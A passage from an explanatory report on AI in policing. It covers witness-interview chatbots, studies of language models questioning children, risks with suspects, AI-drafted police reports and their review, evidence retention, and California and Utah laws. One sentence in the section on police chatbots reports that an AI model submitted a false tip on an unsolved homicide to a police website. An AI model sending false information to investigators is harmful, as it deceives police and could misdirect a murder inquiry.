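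A scripted chatbot can also help a witness remember more later. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) tested a chatbot based on the short, fixed questions that police in England and Wales ask at the scene. Ten minutes after watching an event, some of the 90 participants answered these questions in the chatbot, some answered them in person, and the rest gave no account. A week later, an interviewer questioned everybody face to face. The chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, the in-person group 52.5 and the control group 38.2. The difference between the chatbot and in-person groups was not significant. About 89% or 90% of what these two groups reported was accurate, compared with 85% for the control group.

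In an interview in The Psychologist, a researcher on the Westminster project suggests sending people who were at a large event a link to the chatbot. This seems sensible when an officer can't reach everybody.

### Language models that question children

A language model composes each question during the interview, so it may bring up things the witness has not mentioned. Most research on how well models follow interviewing guidelines concerns children, who are especially vulnerable to leading questions. Department of Justice Canada's *Child forensic interviewing* describes the usual interview structure: ground rules, practice at telling a story, a free account with mainly open questions, a break, and then specific questions about anything missing.

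In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (2025), Sun, Pang and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 interview 40 children aged six to eight about a short video, while university students with no interview training interviewed 38 others. An assistant typed the children's answers into the chatbot and read its questions aloud. The model and the students received nearly the same instructions, including an instruction to always try to use open questions.

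Both the model and the students asked mostly closed questions, which made up 63% of the model's questions and 58% of the students'. The researchers counted only one fully open question among the model's 435. Another 29% of the model's questions were "what", "when" or "how" questions, which the researchers also count as good practice, compared with 21% of the students'.

The model still obtained about as many different correct details per child as the students (8.5 against 7.5, not a significant difference) with less than half as many questions. The children also gave it fewer false details, 2.05 on average against 3.45. The rate of false details per question did not differ significantly, so the model's slight advantage may come mostly from asking fewer questions.

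The recommended questions drew more false details per question than the others (0.176 against 0.121), which the researchers had not expected. But they also drew more correct details (1.578 against 0.965). About 90% of the details were correct with the recommended questions and 89% with the others, so in this experiment open questions produced longer answers that were about equally accurate.

*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals, a harder test than comparing them with untrained students. In the first of two tasks, GPT-4 and 60 psychologists wrote single follow-up questions to excerpts from interviews. GPT-4 used open invitations 67.8% of the time and the psychologists 5.4%. In the second, GPT-4 and professional interviewers each held ten-minute interviews with computer-generated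 children. Only 33% of GPT-4's questions were of a recommended type, compared with 73% of the professionals'.

Part of that second gap could come from the scoring, because software classified GPT-4's questions and people classified the professionals'. When people rechecked a sample, they agreed with the software 76.5% of the time. Even if every disagreement had gone against GPT-4, its share would rise only to about 57%. The model could write a good question with a page of text in front of it, but it did not keep doing so over a conversation. This supports using the model to suggest questions to a trained interviewer instead of letting it run the interview.

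*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026), a newer pair of experiments, supports the same division of labour. When the model wrote the opening conversation that puts a child at ease, the children talked more and later remembered more accurately. When it wrote the questions about the event, it used fewer open prompts than trained interviewers, and the children made more errors about central details. *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary from HEUNI, a European crime prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, favours tools that complement trained professionals rather than replace them.

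ChatGPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 that Järvilehto and colleagues used both date from 2023. Today's models follow instructions much more reliably, so a current one would probably ask far more open questions. But the children in these studies either had watched a harmless video or were not real, so the studies don't show how well even a better model would question a child who was frightened, ashamed or protecting a parent.

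### Police chatbots for the public

Most police chatbots so far answer questions instead of asking them. Bobbi, which Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched in November 2025, answers common non-emergency queries. People cannot use it to report a crime, according to Police Professional's *Forces first in the UK to trial new AI virtual assistant* (2025). Reading Today's *Police reveal how AI chatbot is changing the way the public reports* (2026) reports about 200 conversations a day in the first six months, which would total about 36,000. In October, Isle of Wight Radio's *Police AI Assistant Shortlisted For National Innovation Award* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 enquiries. The two figures may cover different forces or count different things.

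Even a chatbot like Bobbi can receive evidence. Somebody who types "My ex took my phone last night, what should I do?" has given a first account of a possible crime, probably before speaking to any officer. The force should keep that message, and the chatbot should not ask for more details.

Cambridgeshire Police is among the forces piloting Citizen Assist, which lets residents report some non-emergency crimes through an AI conversation (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). When victims report this way, their first account depends partly on the software's questions. Independent experts will scrutinise how police in the county use AI (Elworthy, 2026, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI*). They could start by asking for the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its conversations, and checking whether the chatbot comments on people's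 answers.

The government also plans to use AI to route calls to 101, the police non-emergency number (Baldock, 2026, *New AI system set to triage non-emergency police calls*). The line receives 20 million calls a year, and about a fifth are meant for other organisations, according to the official announcement, *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*. Routing calls is less risky than taking reports, as long as the system asks only what it needs to direct the call.

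Police who question people online also have to establish that a person is answering. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had sent a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders. A spam filter caught it before it reached detectives.

Software could also suggest questions to an officer during an interview, one of the possible uses Milne and May list. The closest tool police have tried may be Cecil, an assistant that gives Humberside officers procedural advice in the field, according to BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice*. Unlike procedural advice, a suggested question can introduce details the witness has not mentioned. A points-to-prove tool would do this if it led the officer to ask Anna about the push. A safer prompt would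 use only what she has already said: "You said it was so quick. Tell me more about that."

### Suspects

Suspects need separate treatment because what they say can be used to convict them, and because those in custody can't just end the chat. In England and Wales, an officer who has grounds to suspect someone of an offence must caution them before asking about it. The officer tells them that they do not have to say anything, that it may harm their defence if they fail to mention something they later rely on in court, and that what they say may become evidence. Suspects at a police station can get free legal advice, and their lawyer can object to an improper question. American police must give the Miranda warnings before questioning someone in custody, and European Union law gives suspects a right to a lawyer.

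A chatbot can display a caution, but an officer also has to notice when a suspect has not understood it. Problems with cautions will probably arise first in crime reporting. Suppose Lee uses a chatbot to report that a woman hit him outside the station, and then types that he had grabbed her phone. An officer taking the report would have to stop and caution him before asking about the phone. If the chatbot replies "Tell me more about the phone", which is a good open question for a witness, it is questioning a suspect without a caution or a lawyer.

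Some innocent people confess because they want the questioning to end. Others come to believe that they committed the crime, which is the most damaging form of contamination. Milne and May write that accusatory methods raise the risk of false confessions. They cite John Baldwin's 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews in England and Wales, in which officers routinely tried to confirm what they already assumed. Telling a suspect that an answer is "not in line with the evidence", as GPT-4 told witnesses in the robbery experiment, puts pressure on them to change it. If the model has hallucinated the evidence, the suspect is under the same pressure as if someone had deliberately lied to them.

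A model that has the case file can also reveal details from it. Detectives often hold back details that only the offender would know, to test confessions. If a chatbot's question mentions that the thief ran towards the canal, Lee's later mention of the canal doesn't show that Lee already knew about it.

The Méndez Principles, which an international group of experts published in 2021, set out an alternative to interrogation aimed at confessions. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture. Under the principles, interviewers should gather accurate information through rapport and without coercion, with legal safeguards throughout. Interviewers should also be trained professionals who recognise vulnerable people and adapt to them. The principles are not binding law.

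A chatbot does not get angry, so in one respect it might suit these principles better than a tired detective. But the experiments with witnesses and child avatars do not show whether it would recognise a suspect who is confused or desperate to please. Researchers have found a safer use for models in training, where they play the suspect and a mistake does not contaminate anyone's evidence. *Using large language model–based artificial intelligence (AI) suspects to train strategic use* (2026), published in *Law and Human Behavior*, tested whether practice with AI suspects carries over to interviews with humans, using 78 people as interviewers and 78 as mock suspects. The early evidence suggests that it does. Based on current research, police should not let a model question a real suspect.

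### When the officer reads the draft first

Officers are witnesses too, and a report-writing tool can give them a fluent account of an incident before they have recalled it themselves. An officer who half remembers Lee's hand moving toward his waistband may read in the AI draft that Lee reached "into" it, and then remember that. The experiments did not test officers reading AI drafts, but the misleading summary in *Slip Through the Chat* is a fair comparison, and it increased false memories without any conversation. If two officers read drafts from the same recording, they may also both adopt the same mistake.

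The obvious safeguard is for officers to dictate or type their own account of what they saw, heard and did, and why, before they see the draft, the transcript or the video. The software timestamps and locks this account before it produces the draft. Any later corrections go into the report, and the first account stays unchanged.

An early account has two possible benefits, and the evidence for one is much stronger. It can help the officer remember more, as it did for the witnesses in Dando and Adam's experiment, but it may not protect the officer's memory from a misleading draft. In *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview*, Bird and colleagues (2024) exposed 141 people to misinformation one to two weeks after an event. Those who had written their own account soon after the event, using either a structured form or free recall, were just as susceptible as those who had not.

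The officer may still adopt the draft's mistake, but the officer's first account remains useful because the draft cannot have influenced it. A supervisor or defence lawyer can compare that account with the report. If the officer first described a hand moving toward the waistband, but the hand is inside the waistband in the report, someone can ask why and check the video.

Officers could dictate a short account during the few minutes they already wait for Draft One's transcript. This could ease any objection they may have that the safeguard adds work to a tool meant to reduce it. Axon could provide most of this safeguard by storing the notes that officers can already give Draft One and requiring them before the draft appears.

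Some defence lawyers will exploit every difference between the two versions, and police unions may worry about this. But honest memories do differ from recordings, and it is easier for a prosecutor to explain that to a jury than to explain why an officer's memory matches a machine's mistake.

### Rules for a model that asks questions

The following rules suit a chatbot that questions witnesses. Most of them also apply to software that suggests questions to an officer.

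1. Explain the ground rules, ask for a free account and let the person finish before asking anything else.
2. Use only details that the person has already mentioned. The model should not have access to the case file or to other witnesses' accounts, and a second program should check each question against the person's own words before it appears.
3. Never tell the person that an answer is right, wrong, expected or helpful. A fixed, neutral acknowledgement such as "Thank you" is enough.
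4. Accept "I don't know" and "I'm not sure", and do not ask the same question again in other words.
5. Leave necessary questions about new matters to the end, and have trained interviewers write them in advance. "What was the light like?" is better than "Was the light good?"
6. Tell people that they are dealing with software, check that a person is answering, and let them switch to a human at any point.
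7. Hand over to a trained officer if the person is a child, seems distressed or vulnerable, may be in danger, or says something that could make them a suspect. Serious offences should go to an officer from the start.
8. Save the model's instructions and every question and answer word for word, including questions that the software suggested and the officer did not ask.
9. Check the types of question regularly. Szojka and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Question Type Coding Of Forensic Interviews And Trial Testimony*, trained a language model for this purpose on 351,920 questions from interviews and trials involving children. A force could run a similar classifier over all its chatbot's interviews, with trained interviewers checking a sample, and suspend the chatbot if it starts asking leading questions.

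## Whether an officer's check and signature are enough

Police forces and vendors guard against all these errors mainly by requiring an officer to approve the text. An officer who uses Draft One types their name under a statement, which each agency can reword. In Axon's default version, the officer confirms that they reviewed the report in detail, calls it "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and agrees to testify to its accuracy.

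The argument for relying on this goes as follows:

1. The officer was there and remembers what happened.
2. The officer reads the draft carefully before signing it.
3. A careful reader who was there will notice anything false or missing and correct it.
4. The signed text is therefore the officer's own account.

An officer's signature gives the court a person to question and the officer a reason to take care. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, warned officers that certifying a report with factual errors could put them on a list of unreliable witnesses, according to Fair and Just Prosecution. But the threat of a penalty only helps with errors that officers can notice.

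### What the officer remembers

Fortune describes a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, named Gilbert, who received a draft report in eight seconds and called it 100% accurate. The draft included the colour of the car the suspects had run from, which another officer had mentioned but Gilbert did not remember hearing. The detail may well be correct and useful, but Gilbert can't check it from memory. If the software had misheard "grey" as "green", he would have had no reason to object. The report could avoid this problem by attributing the colour to the other officer's remark on the recording.

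The argument is weaker still for witness statements. The officer who interviews Anna was not outside the station when the man took her phone, so the officer remembers only the interview. Calder and colleagues point out that finding an omission or an invention in a statement depends partly on the memories of the people who took part.

Reading the draft can also change the officer's memory of the incident, which they need to check the draft. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested this on 432 people in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated report about it, which was either accurate or contained false information. The false information significantly impaired their memory and influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified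 strongly with the police.

The researchers tried two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report, and watching the body-camera footage. Both were largely effective, although *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team's conference abstract, calls the protection "partial". An officer who lived through an incident may resist a false detail better than someone who read a summary of it. But officers have to stay alert through hundreds of reports, and the study only had participants check one.

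### Why attention fades

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as closely as one's own work. The ACLU argues that language models are wrong just rarely enough to lull people into complacency. If 5% of drafts contain a material error, an officer will find nothing important to correct in 19 out of 20. At 1%, an officer who writes three reports a shift will get a draft with such an error about once every 33 shifts. A more accurate tool therefore makes careful checking feel more like a waste of time.

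Tired officers will probably check less. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers in England and Wales, says in *Acting National Chair responds to HMICFRS State of Policing 2025-26 report* (2026) that workloads are growing and fatigue is widespread. It campaigns for its members, so it has an interest in saying this.

The King County prosecutors saw an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They thought a reviewing officer with a deadline could easily miss this small error, which would matter more if the defence asked the named officer to testify.

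A supervisor's approval is a weak safeguard. In the experiment by Adams and others, supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete than ordinary ones but approved them as often. They had no recording to check for what was missing. Automation bias does not explain the approvals, because the supervisors did not know which reports involved AI.

### Reading the draft is different from checking it

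In Police Professional, Simon Thorne distinguishes between reading a text to see whether it looks reasonable and checking it against the underlying evidence. Officers can do the first in a minute or two. "Review" can mean either, but the difference matters for most of the errors in this table.

| Error in the draft | Does it look wrong on the page? | Would the officer's memory help? | Would the recording reveal it? |
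|---|---|---|---|
| An officer turns into a frog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The draft names an officer who was not there | No | Probably | Often |
| Anna's "might have" is missing | No | Only if the officer remembers her exact words | Yes |
| Lee reaches "into" his waistband instead of "toward" it | No | Perhaps | Only the video, if the camera caught it |
| The draft leaves out a bruise that nobody mentioned | No | Yes, unless the officer has forgotten it | Only the video, if the bruise is visible |

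Omissions are especially hard to find because there is no sentence to check. An officer can compare every sentence in the draft with the recording, find them all true, and still miss a bruise that the draft left out. To find omissions, the officer has to go through the whole recording and check whether each important detail appears in the draft.

People miss errors even when they have the recording. In an experiment by Harrington's group, only 40% of participants corrected a misheard phrase, although they had the audio and were looking for mistakes. A more important phrase might get more attention, but the result is a reason not to assume that an officer with the recording will catch nearly every error. Officers should listen to the recording before they read the transcript, to reduce the transcript's influence on what they hear.

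### Blanks, squirrels and minimum edits

Axon has added several features to make officers read their drafts. The placeholders in square brackets are the most useful, because they mark gaps that the model might otherwise fill with guesses. But officers can also fill these gaps with guesses. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has a placeholder for "any final instructions or safety advice given to the driver" at the end of a traffic stop. An officer who can't remember may put down what they usually say to drivers. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, a law review article, examines "factual gap-filling" among other problems.

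An agency can also have Draft One plant obvious errors, which the officer must remove before copying or submitting the text. Axon's examples include a spy network that turns out to be a group of trained squirrels and a criminal sentenced to walk the plank in a community pool. Officers who find these errors have at least skimmed the text, but they can do so without thinking about the incident. The exercise may also teach them to look for absurd errors, when the dangerous ones are plausible.

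The minimum-edit setting requires officers to change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words, although an agency can make this only a recommendation. Removing a planted error does not count towards the total, but deleting or moving other words does. In a 400-word draft with a 10% minimum, an officer can meet the requirement by deleting one 40-word paragraph without reading the rest. If the draft was accurate, the deletion may make it worse. Text that replaces a placeholder also counts, so an officer might reach the minimum just by filling in the blanks.

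Where an agency uses another company's records system, officers can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the signature box appears. Officers have also bypassed the guardrails meant to deter them from submitting reports they had not read. Public records obtained by EFF show that Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had allowed this on at least three occasions.

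A better test would insert plausible errors, such as "into" for "toward", in drafts from closed cases, where a missed error could not reach a court. Officers would check the drafts under normal time pressure, and the department would record the share of errors they caught, which it could use to decide whether human review is good enough.

### How many errors get through

Suppose that officers receive 100,000 drafts, that 5% contain a material error, and that officers catch 80% of those errors. With one such error in each faulty draft, the number of faulty reports that remain is

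100,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 1,000

These rates are invented, but varying them shows how much depends on each:

| Drafts with a material error | Share that officers catch | Faulty reports left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 250 |
| 5% | 80% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 3,000 |
| 2% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 200 |

If an upgrade reduced the share of drafts with errors from 5% to 2%, but officers trusted the tool more and caught only 50% of the faulty drafts instead of 80%, 1% of reports would still be faulty after the officer's check, the same as before. A department therefore can't judge an upgrade by the quality of its drafts alone.

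The average catch rate also doesn't show which errors survive. Suppose half of the 5,000 errors are obvious and half are plausible. If officers catch all the obvious ones and 60% of the plausible ones, they catch 80% overall. The 1,000 errors they miss are all plausible, so prosecutors and defence lawyers will struggle to notice them too.

For the same reason, a second reader may add little. A supervisor who reads only the text might catch 10% of the 1,000 remaining errors, leaving 900, whereas one who caught 80% would leave 200.

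### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police's mistake about Maccabi Tel Aviv shows what can happen when several people handle a text and none of them checks it. On 24 October 2025, the force gave a written report to the group advising Birmingham City Council on safety at Maccabi's match against Aston Villa. The report said that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham, on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists this among eight inaccuracies in the report. Someone at the force told Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, that the claim came from a search using Microsoft Copilot.

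A police commander prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. According to the IOPC, the staff member who allegedly found the false information through AI searches did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. That person, the former chief constable and three other officers are under investigation, and the IOPC has made no findings against them.

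The advisory group had recommended excluding Maccabi's fans eight days before the invented match appeared, so the match did not cause the original ban. AI may still have influenced that decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a commander's letter of 10 October included information from an AI search about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam. The advisory group later made a fresh decision based on the 24 October report and upheld the ban.

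The group did not challenge the police evidence firmly, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Some of the errors became public only after The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report. The chief constable told MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search. He corrected this six days later. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out.

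Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, meaning that officers gave too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed. Such bias is a serious problem for any check based on plausibility, because an officer who is convinced that Lee is a robber will find "He pushed me" believable.

West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that inspectors want chief constables to put robust quality checks on AI-assisted intelligence. Each check should be assigned to a named person, who compares the document with a named source. Otherwise, five people can approve a document while each assumes someone else has verified it.

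### Officers make mistakes without AI too

Defenders of these tools can reasonably reply that people also write inaccurate reports. The West Midlands report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told inspectors that the real number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match in Paris. The chief constable called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". Calder and colleagues suggest that using a tool may make officers more alert to omissions.

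To tell whether a tool makes reports more or less accurate, we need to know how often unaided officers make errors as well as how often the tool does. Suppose 1% of reports written with a tool still contain material errors after human review. The tool would halve the number of faulty reports if unaided officers made such errors in 2% of their reports, but double it if they made them in only 0.5%.

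A randomised comparison could test whether an officer's check and signature are enough. A department would randomly assign similar incidents to officers writing with or without AI drafts. Independent reviewers, who would not know which reports involved AI, would compare the signed reports with the full recordings and any other evidence, and count material errors and omissions in both groups. They would have to exclude statements that no recording can confirm, such as why an officer felt afraid.

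Such a trial would need about 2,300 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%. A small department could not run a trial this large, but a national body or a group of large departments could.

### What proper checking costs

Fort Collins reported that Draft One saved its officers 15 minutes per report. If an officer replays a 20-minute recording to check the draft, the report takes five minutes longer than it would have without Draft One. The randomised trial in Manchester found no change in completion time, as *From Weapons to Events* (2026) also notes, so any extra checking there would have made reports take longer. Thorne argues that criminal justice may have to accept this extra time. A department probably can't have both the time saving and a full check of every report.

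An officer could check only the sentences that matter most to the arrest, the charge or the use of force. Axon already displays the recording and transcript beside the draft, so the officer could replay each passage from its timestamp. Six passages at half a minute each would take three minutes. This would catch many false statements but not omissions, which is another reason for officers to record their own account before they see the draft.

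For cases likely to lead to a charge, someone other than the report's author should review the full recording. That will be difficult in the United States, where about three quarters of law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Neighbouring agencies could share a reviewer. For minor incidents, a reviewer could check one report in 20 at random, which would take an average of one minute per report if the recordings last 20 minutes. Most individual errors would remain, but the department would learn how often its officers miss them.

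An agency that lacks the resources to check reports on serious cases properly should keep Draft One's default block on felonies and arrests and have officers write those reports themselves.

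## Chain of custody, audit trails and the keeping of drafts

The officer who signs the report will miss some errors. When one is found later, a lawyer or investigator can trace it to the recording, the software or the officer only if the police kept the right records.

### How police protect a recording

Chain of custody is the record of where an item of evidence came from, who handled it and whether anyone changed it. The police keep a knife in a sealed bag with a list of signatures, and they keep the original file of a digital recording with a hash value and an access log.

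A hash value is a short code that software calculates from the whole file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and the chance that two different files share a code by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If the police calculate the code when the camera uploads a video, and an expert gets the same code from the file a year later, nobody has altered the file since the upload.

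A hash can't show whether somebody changed the file before it was first hashed, or whether the officer switched the camera on late. A short clip or a copy in another format has a different hash from the original, so the police must record who made it and how. The access log shows who opened, copied or downloaded the file.

### Why a generated text needs a longer record

Police could hash the signed report to show that nobody changed it after the signature, but a language model's errors enter the report before then. Police also need to keep the AI draft, because running the tool again may produce a different one.

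A health worker told California legislators that software had described an HIV-positive patient as an "intravenous drug user" after the patient mentioned pine needles in their yard (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 524*, 2025). Anyone with the recording and the draft could find the cause of the error in minutes, but in the final note alone, the drug use looks like something the patient admitted.

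The table shows a full record for one report in the American version of the invented robbery case. Officer Reed stops Lee, the suspect, and later signs a report stating that Lee "reached into his waistband". The agency has switched off the default setting that blocks drafts for felonies and arrests.

| Item kept | Entry in Reed's case | What Lee's lawyer could not find out without it |
|---|---|---|
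| Source file, hash and access log | 14 minutes of video from Reed's camera | Is this the recording that the software used, and has anyone altered it? |
| Machine transcript | "He's reaching! Show me your hands!" | Did the software mishear something before it wrote the draft? |
| Prompt | The vendor's instructions, the incident details and Reed's typed note, "suspect went for waistband" | Did Reed suggest the waistband to the model? |
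| Model version | The name and date of the model | Did the agency ever test the version that wrote this draft? |
| Settings | Standard length, no minimum edit | Had the agency turned off a safeguard? |
| AI draft | "He reached toward his waistband." | Did the model or a person write "into"? |
| Edits | Reed changes "toward" to "into" at 23:52 | Who changed the word, and had they replayed the video first? |
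| Final signed text | "He reached into his waistband", signed at 23:54 | Which version did Reed vouch for? |

In this example, Reed wrote "into", the word that strengthens the grounds for a search. If the AI draft had not been kept, Lee's lawyer might wrongly blame the software for that word. Reed may be right, because Reed saw the hand and the software had only the sound, but the lawyer now knows to ask Reed about it. If the AI draft had already said "into", the lawyer would ask whether Reed had noticed the word.

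Anyone with the AI draft and the signed text can use a word processor to list every difference between them. A full edit history adds the time and author of each change, which matters most when a supervisor has also edited the report. The model version and settings are most useful to someone looking for the same fault across many reports. An agency that can't keep everything should prioritize the recording, the transcript, the officer's notes and the AI draft.

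### A notice, a log and a kept draft do different jobs

Laws on AI-written reports often treat three safeguards as if they were one:

- An AI-use notice tells the reader that AI helped to write the document. It doesn't identify which sentences the AI wrote.
- An audit trail is the log of who used the tool, on which recording, with what output and what later edits. Many products and laws use the term for a much shorter log that leaves out the output and the edits.
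- Retention of the AI draft preserves the text itself, so that somebody can compare it with the recording and the signed report.

If the police only give notice, Lee's lawyer knows to ask for the draft, but the police may not have kept it. If they keep a log but give no notice, the lawyer may never learn that the log exists. If they save the draft without a log, it is hard to link the draft to a particular recording or officer.

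### What EFF found in 2025

In 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on police records, emails and Axon's manuals. EFF found that the product saved neither its first draft nor any later version, so the draft was lost once an officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window.

One of Axon's product managers told a roundtable that the company had chosen not to store the original draft, to spare police and prosecutors extra "disclosure headaches". He added that customers would not have to worry about extra copies "floating around". EFF concluded that Axon had deliberately designed the product to avoid audits. A more charitable reading is that Axon wanted a single official copy in the police records system, but the remark about disclosure shows that it was also thinking about the courts.

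Draft One's logs showed when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but EFF found no way to export a list of all the reports the tool had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said in response to a records request that they could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months because it required a notice in each one and could search for the words "draft one".

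The police in Frederick, Colorado, had the same difficulty when a journalist asked for their AI-written reports. An Axon employee first told them that pulling the entries from each officer's log was "not going to be graceful". Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, so it knew more about the department's use of the tool than the department did, and it then exported the data itself.

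Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, cites a news investigation that found police in Lafayette and in Fort Collins, Colorado, had deliberately turned off the default notices. Some police chiefs also did not know which reports AI had drafted, because officers pasted the text into reports they said they had written themselves. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, decided to refuse AI-assisted narratives, but a prosecutor can't enforce such a rule if nobody can tell which reports AI helped write.

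EFF later also pointed out that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report can claim that the AI wrote the contradictory part, and without the draft nobody can easily disprove it. The missing draft also leaves an officer who makes this claim truthfully unable to prove it.

### What Draft One keeps in 2026

Axon has since fixed part of the problem. According to its May 2026 guide, an agency can now run a report on all its officers' use of Draft One. For each request, the log lists the officer's name and IP address, the recordings used and the incident details.

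These logs already allow a simple check on whether officers review drafts. Most adults need more than a minute and a half to read 400 words. If an officer signs a 400-word report 30 seconds after requesting the draft, the officer has not read it properly. A longer gap is much weaker evidence that the officer did read it, because the officer may have spent the time on something else.

In response to new laws, Axon planned to add an option in December 2025 for keeping original drafts. Axon leaves it off by default to avoid storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. When the option is on, the software keeps the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report and began editing, but not the later edited versions. An agency can download the saved drafts as plain text, and the system logs each download and deletion.

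Before inserting a draft, an officer can ask for a shorter or longer one, or add details and generate it again. Axon's guide defines the original as the "initial version" that the officer reviews before inserting it, but does not explain what happens to versions the officer replaced or discarded. This gap is important because those versions could still influence the officer's memory.

The log entries in the guide leave out the officer's notes, the model version and Axon's hidden instructions. Saving the edits should not be technically difficult. When an agency requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, Draft One already calculates the share changed, so it must compare the edited text with the draft.

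### California's SB 524, clause by clause

California's Senate Bill 524 is the strictest law on AI-written police reports in force in the United States so far. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025. It became section 13663 of the state's Penal Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Felix, Kanewske and Elliott (2026), in *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape*. These are its main clauses, from the text that CalMatters (2025) publishes:

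| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) Notice | The report names every AI program used and states that AI wrote it "either fully or in part", on each page or in the body of the text | Which passages the AI wrote |
| (a)(2) Signature | The person who prepared the report verifies that they reviewed it and that the facts are true and correct | Any duty to check the recording |
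| (b)(1) First draft | The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report | Later drafts and edits |
| (b)(2) Status of drafts | Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement | Whether the defence receives the draft |
| (c) Audit trail | The agency keeps a log of who used AI and which footage they used, for as long as it keeps the report | Prompts, notes, settings and model version |
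| (d) Vendors | A vendor may not share, sell or otherwise use the agency's information, except for the agency's purposes or under a court order | Limits on access for "system refinement", which the law allows |

The law's broad exception for vendors lets them access the data to troubleshoot, reduce bias, improve accuracy or refine the system. The law doesn't specify whether refining includes training a new model on victims' words.

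A definition at the end of the law narrows it further, to software that drafts narratives from camera audio or video and software that turns an officer's dictated report into a narrative. On a literal reading, the law does not cover an officer who types a few lines into ChatGPT and pastes the result into a report, although Felix and colleagues describe it as covering any report that AI wrote in full or in part. The law also applies only to state and local agencies, so it would not cover immigration agents like the one in Chicago who used ChatGPT.

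An early version of the bill, which LegiPlex reproduces, required agencies to keep every draft and the software to save every change. Legislators later reduced this to the first draft alone and allowed a notice in the body of the text instead of on every page. KVPR (2025), a public radio station, still reported after the signing that the notice had to appear at the bottom of each page.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and associations of police chiefs and rank-and-file officers opposed it. Senator Jesse Arreguín, who wrote the bill, told the Assembly committee that existing products could add the notice, keep a log and save the relevant audio and video, but he did not mention saving the draft. When Newsom signed the bill, EFF wrote that departments using Draft One would have to get Axon to change it, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon then added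 the new option, so the law seems to have changed the product for customers in other states too.

If only the first draft is kept instead of all drafts, a reader can still find every lasting change by comparing it with the signed report. But the comparison will not show the order of the changes or who else edited the text. If a supervisor changes "toward" to "into" and Reed signs the report, the records required by law would not show that the supervisor made the change.

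### Utah and the bills of 2026

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025. It requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI. Any police report or other police record written with the help of such AI must include a notice of the AI's use and the author's certification that they read the document and reviewed it for accuracy.

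The Utah law covers more documents than California's and is not limited to particular kinds of software, so it would apply to a report written with ChatGPT. But it doesn't require an agency to keep a draft or a log. When a Draft One report said that an officer in Heber City had turned into a frog, the law did not require the department to keep the draft containing the error.

In 2026 the same Utah senator proposed a useful addition. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required each agency to publish a list of the safeguards in its software, such as minimum edits and blocked offences, and to state whether it required each one, did not use it or let employees turn it off. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 0, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking out its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial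 Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

A bill in the New York State Senate would go further than California's law by requiring the software to log every change after the first draft and everything used to create the report, including photographs, phone records and "other inputs". That should cover the notes that Draft One discards. In Virginia, a bill would have required police to declare their use of AI in the report and make that report available to the person under investigation. A House committee postponed the bill until the next session, according to VPAP's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use* (2026).

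### Is anyone complying?

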